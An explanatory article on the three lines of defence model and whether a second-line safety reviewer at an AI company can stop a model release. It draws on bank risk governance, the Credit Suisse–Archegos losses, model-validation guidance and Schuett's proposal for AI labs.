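# Three lines of defence in AI companies: the second-line safety role and its authority to stop a release

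## The three lines model and the place of the second line

The three lines model divides responsibility for risk within an organisation. The managers who run the business form the first line and own the risks it creates. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which supports, monitors and challenges those managers. Internal auditors form the third line. They check how the other two lines handle risk and report to the board of directors. Banks widely adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in the 2020s researchers began to propose it for companies that build AI models.

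Suppose a safety reviewer at an AI company has studied the test results of a new model and thinks the company should not release it, while the head of product has studied the same results and wants to go ahead. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body whose papers define the three lines model, leaves the decision with management. It expects the reviewer to speak up and allows for her to have a route to the board. Each company, or its regulator, has to settle separately whether she can also hold the launch.

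### What each line does, and whom it answers to

The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) was the standard text for years. Its first line is operational management. Managers own the risks because they design the controls into the systems they run, and they have to fix a control when it fails. In an AI company, these managers would be the heads of research and product.

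The second line consists of functions that management sets up to help build and monitor controls. These are typically a risk management function, one or more compliance functions, and a controller who oversees financial reporting. Their staff provide risk frameworks and training, watch for new problems and warn operational managers about them, and check that known faults get fixed in time.

The third line, internal audit, gives senior management and the board assurance, meaning independent confirmation that the controls work and that the people who oversee them do their job. The governing body, in most companies the board of directors, sits above all three lines and oversees management on behalf of shareholders and others with an interest in the company. External auditors and regulators can add further checks.

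The second line is part of management, and this matters most for the dispute over the launch. The IIA's 2013 summary gives the second line "limited independence" and has it report primarily to management, whereas internal audit has "greater independence" and reports to the governing body. The IIA reasoned that second-line staff may change the controls themselves, so they cannot give the board a truly independent opinion of those controls. *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, the 2020 revision of the paper, still describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

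Internal audit's independence is much better protected than the second line's. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the executive without management present. The IIA asks for none of this for a chief risk officer, the executive who heads the second line. It notes that organisations may want, and regulators may require, the chief risk officer to report directly to the board, and that this can give the officer some independence even from the most senior managers.

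The IIA's reasoning weighs against giving auditors the power to stop a launch. Auditors stay independent by taking no part in management's decisions, including those on risk, and by not giving assurance on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible. Holding back a product is a management decision, and an auditor who had made it could not afterwards judge whether the company makes such decisions well. If the power is to go to someone below the chief executive who has no launch to deliver, that person must be in the second line.

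### What the 2020 revision changed

The most visible change was the name, from "Three Lines of Defense" to "Three Lines Model". When the IIA (2020) announced the revision, it argued that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), from the institute's British and Irish affiliate, likewise says that "defence" suggested controlling and avoiding risk. Eulerich (2021), in *The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance*, also points to practical problems. Small companies could not always afford separate functions, and in many others the departments did not divide as cleanly as the diagram showed.

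The revision strengthened the reviewer's position in one respect, by listing "challenge" among the second line's tasks, alongside expertise, support and monitoring. The IIA had not used that word for the second line in 2013.

The 2020 revision loosened the separation between the lines. In 2013 the IIA had held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate lines. It accepted combinations in exceptional situations, especially in small organisations, but wanted the board to know about them and their effects. The 2020 text describes the lines as roles that all operate at the same time, rather than as parts of an organisation chart. A company may blend the first and second lines or keep them apart, and a single team or even one person may hold duties in both. An AI company whose research team both builds a model and judges whether it is safe can therefore say that it follows the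 three lines model, provided that its managers remain responsible for the risk and its internal audit is independent. Under the 2013 paper, it would have had to justify this arrangement. The IIA updated the paper again in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new auditing standards, without changing the roles of the lines.

### Origins and spread

Nobody has established where the three lines model came from. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that it began in the military, in sport or in quality control, and places its development in the late 1990s or early 2000s. In a 1999 paper on the corporate governance of banks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national supervisors agree on international standards, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in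 a report on operational risk by the Financial Services Authority, then the British financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl on the use of credit ratings in banking rules.

The three lines model was little known until the financial crisis made it a standard. Failures of risk management had helped to cause the crisis, so supervisors paid more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees. They also began to recommend the model by name, as the Basel Committee did in 2012. According to Schuett, many risk managers first heard of it in those years. Outside banking, professional associations spread the model. Eulerich recounts that the European umbrella bodies of internal auditors and risk managers published a version in 2010, and that the model became successful worldwide after the IIA issued its position paper in 2013. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal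 audit* acknowledges that a British parliamentary commission that year blamed bank failures partly on blurred boundaries between the lines and on the dominance of the staff who brought in revenue.

Figures on adoption of the three lines model come largely from internal auditors, who have a professional stake in it. *Combined Assurance* (Huibers, 2015) used an IIA survey with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries and reported that 75% of organisations followed the model, a figure that later writers cite. It is based on 9,093 answers and excludes respondents who did not know the model, about a fifth of those who answered the question. Counting them as non-adopters would lower the figure to roughly 60%. The 75% is made up of 56% who described the model in its textbook form, 13% who said the distinction between the second and third lines was unclear in their organisation, and 6% whose organisation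 regarded internal audit as the second line.

Adoption looks higher in the German-speaking countries. In *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model*, Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues (2020) surveyed 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. According to Schuett, 88% had implemented the three lines model, and the figure was 96% among financial institutions. (Schuett dates the survey to 2021, but the article appeared online in September 2020, so the survey must have taken place before then.) By contrast, Schuett found no mention of the model in large technology companies' filings with the American securities regulator, although all of the companies seemed to have an internal audit function.

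The Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, published in March 2026, reports the most recent survey. Of 3,235 audit and risk professionals surveyed in autumn 2025, 72% said that their organisation used the three lines model to define roles between the second and third lines. Yet 32% of those who answered a related question said that their head of internal audit also oversaw or had duties in a second-line function. So when a company says it has three lines, outsiders still know little about which of them are free to contradict the others.

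### Four grades of power

In 2020, the IIA listed the second line's tasks as monitoring, advice, guidance, testing, analysis and reporting, along with support and challenge. The list does not include a power to stop anything, and "challenge" could mean anything from sending a critical email to blocking a release. It helps to distinguish four grades of power, which a launch can illustrate. Suppose the company plans to release its new model on Monday. The Thursday before, the safety reviewer concludes that the model gives too much help to people who want to break into computer networks. The head of product thinks the model's filters are good enough.

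If she can only *advise*, she writes a memo recommending against the release, and the head of product reads it. He may accept the recommendation, ask for more tests or launch on Monday as planned. Her influence depends on how persuasive she is and on whether anyone besides him will see the memo.

If she can *escalate*, she may take the disagreement over his head, to the chief executive or the board, without asking his permission. A direct reporting line to the board, which the IIA permits, gives her this power. But the launch can go ahead while she waits for an answer. If the next board meeting is three weeks away, customers will already have the model by the time the board hears about it.

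With *stop authority*, she can halt the launch herself. The company cannot release the model until it meets her condition, for instance with a better filter that passes a repeat of the test, or until a higher authority decides to go ahead regardless, which is called an override. The chief executive may still overrule her on Friday afternoon, and the model may still go out on Monday. But if nobody above her responds, the launch does not proceed, whereas under escalation it would. Somebody senior has to decide to release the model against her objection, and if the rules require a written record, it will name that person.

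A *veto* is a refusal that no executive, including the chief executive, can override. If the second-line safety lead has a veto, she can stop a release, and her decision can be appealed only to the board, if the company's rules allow it. The drawbacks are that a mistaken refusal is hard to correct and that a person with no responsibility for the company's revenue can block its main product.

A reviewer's authority, at any level, can be ineffective if the reviewer is not independent of the targets, pay and managers of the business under review. A reviewer whose bonus depends on a launch, or whose next promotion is decided by the head of product, may have a formal veto and never use it. Independence does not guarantee authority either, since a reviewer who answers only to the board may still have no more than a right to give advice. A description of any company's arrangements therefore has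 to report both. In the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, organisations with a separate risk management function most often had it report to a chief risk officer (35%) or to the chief executive (20%). Only 5% had it report primarily to the board, and another 5% to the board's audit committee. In most of these organisations, then, the staff who might object to a launch work for executives who also answer for the company's results.

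### From training to release

The dispute in the example occurs a few days before a public launch, but it can arise much earlier. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, begins with a training run in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until it predicts large quantities of text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, carry out longer tasks and refuse certain requests. Engineers save and test copies along the way, so they start to learn what the model can do before training ends.

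Internal deployment often comes next. Only the company's own staff use the model at this stage, for example to write code or run experiments, and some models never go further. The company may then give access to outside testers or a few selected customers. General release follows, either as a service that runs on computers the company controls or as a download of the model's weights.

A release gate is a point that a model may not pass without recorded approval. A company can put one before a large training run, at a saved copy halfway through, before staff use the model, before the first outsider gets access, or before general release. Each position has a drawback. Before training, for example, the reviewer has only forecasts. Just before release she has the test results, but the company has already spent the money and perhaps announced the date, so the pressure on her to approve is greatest.

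A single review just before release also leaves the earlier stages uncovered. The harm a model could do with access to the company's own systems, and the theft of its weights, are risks from the first day of internal use, but a reviewer whose authority begins at public release has no say over them. Whether a company can still stop a model after launch depends on the form of release. It can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs as a service, but it cannot recall copies of published weights, so the review before publication is the last opportunity to stop the release.

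## Banks: chief risk officers and model validators

Large banks have two second-line roles that resemble that of a safety reviewer at an AI company. The chief risk officer oversees the risks of the whole bank, and model validators test the mathematical models the bank's staff rely on. Bank supervisors have set out in detail what should protect a chief risk officer from the people she has to contradict, but they have written less about what she may stop. Validators are the closer precedent for refusing an AI model, because the American guidance that governed their work from 2011 to 2026 provided for rejecting a model.

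### The chief risk officer's protections

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, reviewed reforms made after the financial crisis in its *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013). It noted that risk managers in the failed or weakened firms had lacked the authority, stature and independence to limit risk-taking.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook chapter *SYSC 21 Risk control* describes the role of chief risk officer for firms such as the banks and insurers among the hundred largest companies on the London stock exchange. The officer should be accountable to the board, fully independent of individual business units, and free to look into any part of the business that could affect the firm's risks. She should tell the board how those risks compare with the firm's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept,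 and should challenge any plan that exceeds it. Day to day, she also reports to a senior executive.

Under FCA guidance, which expands on more general binding rules, the board or one of its committees should approve the chief risk officer's pay, and the firm should not remove her without the board's approval. The FCA adds that in many banks, a majority of the non-executive directors should also have to agree to her removal or any other disciplinary penalty. A chief executive who wanted to dismiss a troublesome risk officer would then have to persuade people who do not work for him.

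The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) add that a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The committee also opposes "dual-hatting", in which the officer holds a second job in the business or in another executive function. The regulators disagree about whether the officer may report to the finance director. The FCA accepts this for everyday purposes, while the FSB advises against it because it weakens the officer's independence.

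By 2013 the chief risk officer reported directly to the chief executive at many banks. Protections at board level were less complete. The FSB wanted the board's risk committee to help set the officer's objectives and review her performance, and directors to meet her without other managers present. National supervisors found that nearly half of the firms in the review, and nearly 65% of those in emerging and developing economies, did not meet all the criteria for the risk management function.

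The FCA does not ask firms to let the chief risk officer block a transaction. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on internal governance* (2021) leave the choice to the bank. A bank that gives the officer a veto over decisions made below board level, such as a loan or a trading limit, should specify the veto's scope, the route of appeal and the board's role. An executive may therefore be able to override the veto, depending on who hears the appeal.

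Risk.net's *Enterprise Risk* benchmarking (2026), a trade publication's study of 52 banks, found that risk teams with formal veto rights were concentrated among the largest lenders and used those rights only as a last resort. Vetoes may be rare because business managers drop weak proposals that they expect the risk team to refuse, or because the risk team does not dare to use its veto. Risk.net concluded that the teams' influence extends beyond their vetoes.

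The same study found that this influence was weaker at product launches. While 72% of respondents said that their bank had fully embedded risk appetite and measures to reduce risk in its business planning, only 50% said the same about launches of new products or services. Risk.net reported that banks were more likely to shut out the second line at product launches and market entry than at the planning stage. This is an unwelcome precedent for safety reviewers, whose main concern is often a launch. The figures come from the banks' own risk managers and don't measure how often a bank changed a product because of an objection.

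### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the findings as the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). After more than 80 interviews, the lawyers concluded that the bank had adequate structures for controlling risk, but that its staff had seen the danger and failed to act on it.

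Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager whose earlier fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It dealt with Credit Suisse's Prime Services business, largely through swaps. In these swaps, the client receives the gains on a block of shares without owning them and pays the bank if they fall. The bank normally offsets its side of the swap, for example by holding the shares, so it makes little profit or loss as long as the client pays. If the client defaults, the bank is left with the falling shares. To cover that risk, the bank collects a deposit called the initial margin at the start.

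Archegos's initial margin was static, meaning it stayed fixed in dollars. Suppose a client takes a swap on $100 million of shares and deposits 7.5%, or $7.5 million. If the shares double in value, the same deposit covers only 3.75% of a $200 million position. The client may also withdraw its $100 million gain in cash, after which a fall of less than 4% would use up the whole deposit. Under dynamic margining, the bank recalculates the deposit as the position grows or becomes riskier.

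Two teams monitored this client. Prime Services Risk was part of the business and set the margins, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, classed it as first line. Credit Risk Management, the second line, was independent of the business. It rated the client's creditworthiness and set two limits on the bank's exposure. One limit applied to *potential exposure*, an estimate of what the bank could lose in a default, excluding the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The other applied to *scenario exposure*, the loss in a simulated market crash.

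Until 2019, Archegos posted an average margin of 20% on its swaps. It then asked for better terms, citing a rival bank, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. According to Paul, Weiss, the bank kept the right to demand more margin on three days' notice but never used it, because the business side feared losing the client. In February 2020 the head of Prime Services Risk died. His successor came from sales, had managed the Archegos relationship for years and had never run a risk unit.

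The breaches began in spring 2020. By April, potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit, and by August it had reached almost $530 million. Scenario exposure was $828 million on 22 July, against a limit of $250 million. The second line knew about these breaches. Its analyst for Archegos complained to his supervisor that Prime Services Risk lacked staff with the courage to resist the sales side, and the supervisor agreed that the unit was not managing the risk adequately. They raised this with the unit, which told them it was making progress.

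Senior risk managers responded to the breaches with repeated concessions. They agreed to the business's proposal to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week", but Archegos was still at almost twice the limit on 1 September. In the autumn, Credit Risk Management twice argued for temporarily allowing more scenario exposure at the British subsidiary that held the swaps, partly because a sudden margin increase might damage the client relationship. In January 2021 it downgraded Archegos's credit rating and at the same time recommended raising the limit on potential exposure to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with the new rating. The investment bank's chief risk officer approved the exception, and the scenario limit doubled to $500 million.

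The concessions were easier to make because the risk teams distrusted the numbers. In January 2020 the bank changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both teams then considered the results unreliable and largely disregarded them. They still had scenario exposure, but Credit Risk Management received verified figures on it only once a month and had to ask the business to run any special test. The second line therefore relied for part of its evidence on the people it was supposed to challenge. It was also short of staff in the United States, and the bank had replaced experienced risk managers with more junior ones.

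Credit Suisse set up a committee to deal with clients like Archegos after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite, in March 2020. The investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired it. At its first meeting, in September 2020, the committee heard about Archegos and asked only to be told of any changes, with no deadline. It did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months. On 8 March 2021 it learned that Archegos's swap positions had reached about $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. It decided that Archegos should move to dynamic margining. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank was to request $250 million, but it never collected the money.

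The amount was much smaller than estimates already made inside the bank. In February, engineers had told the head of Prime Services Risk that the rules for Archegos's other account would require another $3 billion if applied to its swaps. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that he passed this figure to the second line. He had a colleague draw up less strict terms, which would have required about $1.3 billion immediately, and Archegos ignored them. In the same month, Credit Risk Management had proposed asking for $1 billion. The business objected that this would drive the client away, asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit at the bank.

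The second line did have one veto, over payments to Archegos. In February the two risk teams had told the payments department to send Archegos no money unless both the business and the risk function approved. Archegos then began to withdraw its gains. Between 11 and 19 March Credit Suisse paid out $2.4 billion, and both Credit Risk Management and Prime Services Risk approved every payment. They reasoned that Archegos still had $500 million more on deposit than the bank required. Refusing outright would have been legally difficult, because the contract entitled Archegos to its gains. The bank could have responded by calling for more initial margin on three days' notice, but it did not.

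On 22 March shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall. Two days later Archegos told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's demand for $2.7 billion. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer heard about the problem that evening, and neither could recall hearing of Archegos before. Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default on 26 March. The bank's loss was more than 340 times the $16 million in revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

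Regulators stress independence and access to the board most, but these protections would have changed little here unless someone had used them. The group's chief risk officer could not raise with the board a problem that her own department had kept from her. Below her, the second line could set limits, escalate a breach and withhold approval of a payment, but it gave way each time. The committee's rules provided for an appeal to the investment bank's chief executive only if the members disagreed, and the risk managers did not press their disagreement. A safety reviewer at an AI company could fail in the same way by approving launches that she had the authority to block.

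The investigators declined to guess whether other decisions would have reduced the loss. According to Risk.net's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, American rules require the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on its risks, but Paul, Weiss did not discuss who had read them at Credit Suisse. Warnings may therefore have reached senior people earlier than the published account suggests. The bank accepted the findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021). Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reported that the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recouped about $70 million in pay.

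### Do stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Two studies of American banks suggest that banks with stronger risk officers have better results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined data from 1995 to 2010 on more than 70 large, publicly listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). They built an index of the strength of each company's risk function, based on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The index also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

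Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year, after the researchers controlled for other differences. Companies with strong risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

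Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied chief risk officers' reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They measured American banks' performance in 2007 and 2008 by share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital). Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no clear relation to performance or a negative one.

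Neither study can show that changing a bank's organisation chart would make it safer. A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer's power may not be the reason the bank is safer. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's index, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which a bad year prompts a bank to strengthen its risk function. It does not rule out lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk. Aebi and his colleagues studied a single crisis, so their result could depend on which risks happened to materialise in those two years.

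These measures relate only loosely to stop authority. The index counts an officer's rank and pay but not whether the officer ever prevented a transaction. The outcomes measured are losses to the bank and its shareholders. But if an AI company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' networks, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company's share price may barely reflect it.

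### Model validators and the power to reject

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how much they could lose. A model can contain errors, or staff can use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit. In April 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on this "model risk". Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, with technical changes, as its own *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

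The guiding principle in the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on model risk is *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can bring about changes. The letter lists three conditions for it.

Reviewers need the right *incentives*, which are stronger when the reviewers are separate from the developers and when the bank's pay practices and culture support criticism. They need the *competence* to analyse the model and to understand the business that uses it. They also need *influence*, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. At Credit Suisse, the Archegos analyst reported the problem but lacked influence, and his superiors did not use theirs.

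The FDIC text also explains that a bank cannot leave the challenge to a model's users, because they concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay and are less likely to question an output that favours them. The same applies to a product team reading the safety test results of a model it wants to sell. Developers may do some of the testing, but an independent person should review it critically. Supervisors should judge independence by actions and outcomes, such as whether the bank has changed models after validators found faults.

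Validation has three parts. The validator first examines whether the model's design makes sense and whether its assumptions and data fit its purpose. She then monitors the model in use. Finally, she compares its results with what happened. One way to do this is *back-testing*, which means checking the model's forecasts against outcomes from a period that its developers did not use to build it.

The standard example is value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank should exceed only on a given share of days. If the share is 1%, the bank should lose more than the estimate on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If daily results are independent, a bank with a correct model would have ten or more such days in fewer than one year out of a thousand. A validator who counts ten can therefore use that count to challenge the trading desk, although the supervisors warn that such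 tests still need interpretation.

Under the 2011 guidance, if validators found significant faults in a model, the bank should not allow its use, or should permit it only under very tight constraints, until the faults were fixed. If the faults were too severe to fix within the model's design, the bank should reject the model. Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also grant temporary exceptions from the normal validation procedure, subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use. Internal auditors checked whether the validators had the right incentives and did their work properly.

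This comes close to the stop authority described for the reviewer at the AI company. The supervisors did not say that a validator's refusal must bind the chief executive, so it was not necessarily a veto. But by default, a model with serious unresolved faults stayed out of unrestricted use. Credit Suisse lacked this discipline with its potential-exposure model. Risk staff distrusted the model, yet the bank kept using it and discounted its warnings, so the limit that relied on it stopped protecting the bank.

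The comparison with AI models is limited because forecasts of the harm they could do are harder to test. A bank can soon check a value-at-risk model's daily forecasts against its actual trading results. A safety reviewer who thinks that a new model could help an amateur attack a power station has no history of such attacks to test her forecast against. She must rely on experiments and judgement, which the head of product can dispute more easily than a record of past results.

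### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of effective challenge but leaves out most of the language on refusing a model.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
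|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Use before validation is complete | Acceptable where, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Acceptable in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Serious faults | Bar or tightly constrain use; reject the model if the faults are too severe | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model |
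| Authority to restrict use | Risk-control staff should have it | No specific authority; limits on use are one possible control |

The new text still expects challengers to have enough standing to bring about change. But it now gives "urgent business need" as an example of a reason for going ahead before validation is complete, and it no longer says that risk control staff have the authority to restrict a model. The supervisors also wrote that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk function.

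The change in tone accompanies lighter supervision. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text, as the law firm Orrick noted in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so existing habits may outlast it. The new guidance does not prevent a bank from letting its validators reject models.

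The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The supervisors said this was because both are new and developing rapidly, and left banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model. In April the OCC said the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. In the meantime, bankers have to solve many of the problems themselves, especially with agents, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

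Banks that buy a generative model from an outside developer may have no access to its code or training data, a problem validators already know from other purchased software. Under the 2011 guidance, banks in this position were expected to rely more on *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs slightly and observing the effect, and on comparison with other models. They were also expected to validate their own use of the product, however well the seller had tested it. A bank could validate its use of a chatbot by testing it on its own customers' questions, although a fluent answer is harder to score than a forecast of losses.

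Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, has extended its model validators' remit to AI. It gave its model risk office, part of the second line, ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI systems, according to Risk.net's *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. Suzanne Brink, the group's head of responsible AI, described this as true accountability in the second line. The arrangement departs from the textbook model, in which the business owns the risks of what it introduces. It gives the office a strong claim to a say over each system, but may also make it answerable for a roll-out that it should judge independently. Responsibility for a roll-out does not by itself mean that the office can refuse one over a senior executive's objection.

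### Criticisms of the three lines model

*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, 2015), published by the Bank for International Settlements' training institute for supervisors, lists four weaknesses of the three lines model in banks.

They begin with the first line, whose staff have the wrong incentives. Traders and sales managers earn money for the bank by taking risks, so they have reason to neglect the controls they are responsible for under the model. Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos fit this description well, since the business repeatedly chose terms the client would accept over terms that would protect the bank. Defenders of the model can fairly answer that this conflict is the reason for having a second line, but a second line that sees only part of the data cannot make up for a first line that does not want to know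 about the risks. Pay also has to change, for instance through bonuses that the bank can take back. Credit Suisse did take back pay, but only after the loss.

Arndorfer and Minto also argue that the second line lacks independence because it belongs to the same management as the business it challenges. Protections for chief risk officers' pay and jobs address this concern directly, but they protect the chief risk officer more reliably than the analysts under her, who may still worry about their careers. At Credit Suisse, the junior analyst spoke up but the senior managers gave in, so protecting the head of the function would not have been enough.

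Their third complaint is that the second line lacks skill. Specialists who understand complex products can usually earn more by building or selling them. The remedy for this one is mostly money and recruitment. Regulators recognised the problem in their 2011 guidance on models, which made competence a condition of effective challenge. AI companies will probably find it harder to solve than banks do, because few people can assess the most capable models, and the teams that build those models want to hire them too.

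The last weakness is internal audit's assessment of risk, which Arndorfer and Minto consider inadequate and subjective. The Archegos case is some evidence against this view. After the Malachite loss, Credit Suisse's internal auditors listed static margins and a failure to heed warning signs among the causes, and Paul, Weiss found the same faults in the handling of Archegos. The auditors had diagnosed the problem well, but managers did not apply the lessons to other clients in time.

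As a remedy, Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of external auditors and banking supervisors, who would regularly exchange information with internal audit and so act as part of the bank's system of control. They do not depend on the bank's managers for promotion, and supervisors have legal powers that no employee has. But outsiders see less of the daily business and often step in late. If they are counted as a line of defence, managers may also rely on them, which would add another group whose presence reassures the others. Applying the proposal to AI companies would require a supervisor with staff, access and powers comparable to those of a banking regulator.

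Howard Davies, a former head of the British Financial Services Authority, and Maria Zhivitskaya also warn in *Three Lines of Defence* (2018) that several layers of control can create a false sense of security, because the people in each layer assume that somebody in another has dealt with the problem. Paul, Weiss similarly concluded that the Credit Suisse committee's discussions had apparently given its members false comfort that the risk was under control.

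More lines give a bank more chances to catch a mistake only if the lines work separately. If each of two reviewers misses one dangerous launch in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If the second reviewer trusts the first, they still miss one in ten, and everyone believes that two people have checked. Removing the second line would not have resolved the confusion at Credit Suisse, where the two heads of Prime Services, both in the first line, each thought the American swaps business was somebody else's responsibility.

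## The proposal to apply the model to AI companies

Banks adopted the three lines under pressure from their supervisors. For AI companies, the most detailed early proposal came from Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Before he posted his paper in December 2022, consultants, auditors and an American standards agency had mentioned the model in connection with AI, but he found no account specific enough for a company to follow. He later revised the paper for a journal.

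Schuett had in mind large technology companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and medium-sized research labs, among which he then counted OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked whether the model could prevent harm to individuals and society, and gave less attention to the lawsuits and bad publicity that corporate risk managers usually deal with.

### An organisation chart for an AI company

| Line | Who belongs to it | Main tasks | Most senior person |
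|---|---|---|---|
| First | Product managers and research leads | Build the systems, manage their risks, comply with the law, report to the board | Chief technology officer or chief scientific officer |
| Second | Risk management team; legal and compliance team | Support, monitor and challenge the first line | Chief risk officer; for legal matters, the chief compliance or chief legal officer |
| Third | Internal audit team | Assess the first two lines and report shortcomings to the board | Chief audit executive |

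In the first line, responsibility starts with the person closest to the model. At a large company, this is the manager of a single AI product or, if the model is only one component, whoever leads work on that component. For WaveNet, a speech model inside Google Assistant, this would be WaveNet's research lead. At a smaller lab, it is the senior researcher in charge of each project. Above them are middle managers, and an executive for products or research has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advises against dividing that responsibility between several executives because this dilutes it.

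These managers and their staff do much of what outsiders would call safety work. They look for risks, estimate how likely and how serious those risks are, train the model to behave better and decide how much access to give the public. The second line drafts policies, trains staff and supplies expertise the first line lacks, such as knowledge of European AI law. It also checks whether the first line's methods work. The chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process and reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee.

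Schuett suggests that the second line track figures such as the number of risks and incidents identified and the share of staff trained. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the number of identified risks doubles, the company may have a more dangerous model or may have searched harder.

Most large technology companies already had a risk management team in 2022, but it dealt mainly with risks to the business. Schuett proposes widening that team's remit rather than setting up a separate team for AI, because a separate team could leave staff unsure who is responsible. Research labs usually had no risk team, but they could create one or give some of its tasks to people elsewhere in the company. The journal version notes one exception, the Preparedness team that OpenAI had recently formed.

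Internal auditors would interview research leads, attend development meetings and commission outside experts to test a model. They would also examine how well the company had applied the three lines model. Under Schuett's proposal, an ethics board could share this work if the board were independent of management.

### Where safety teams and lawyers belong

Schuett names technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams as candidates for the second line, but writes that companies "should arguably avoid assigning second line responsibilities to them" because such teams rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management. If a company uses them anyway, he says it should prepare them for the wider role, for example with workshops. The journal version repeats the passage unchanged.

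That reason is fairly weak, since a new job description could change how a team sees itself. A stronger reason comes from Schuett's list of first-line duties, which includes adjusting a model with selected training data. The journal version adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the answers they prefer. Where a company's safety researchers do this work, they help to build the product, so they would be assessing their own work if they also judged whether the model is safe enough to release.

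The objection does not apply to every group with "safety" in its name. A team that only tests finished models, and whose members had no part in training them, could review a launch without judging its own work. A company would therefore have to look at what each team does before assigning it to a line of defence.

Schuett's advice could also leave the second line without the technical expertise he expects it to provide. His examples of that expertise are making language models more truthful and, in the journal version, testing them for dangerous abilities. The people who know how to do this are likely to work in the teams he would exclude. A chief risk officer with a staff of lawyers and compliance specialists might be independent of the researchers but unable to tell a good test from a bad one.

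Schuett places the legal and compliance team in the second line, provided its members "do not have any decision power and only support the first line", for instance by writing legal opinions. If the team is itself responsible for making sure that the company complies with the law, it can be part of the first line. The journal version keeps this wording.

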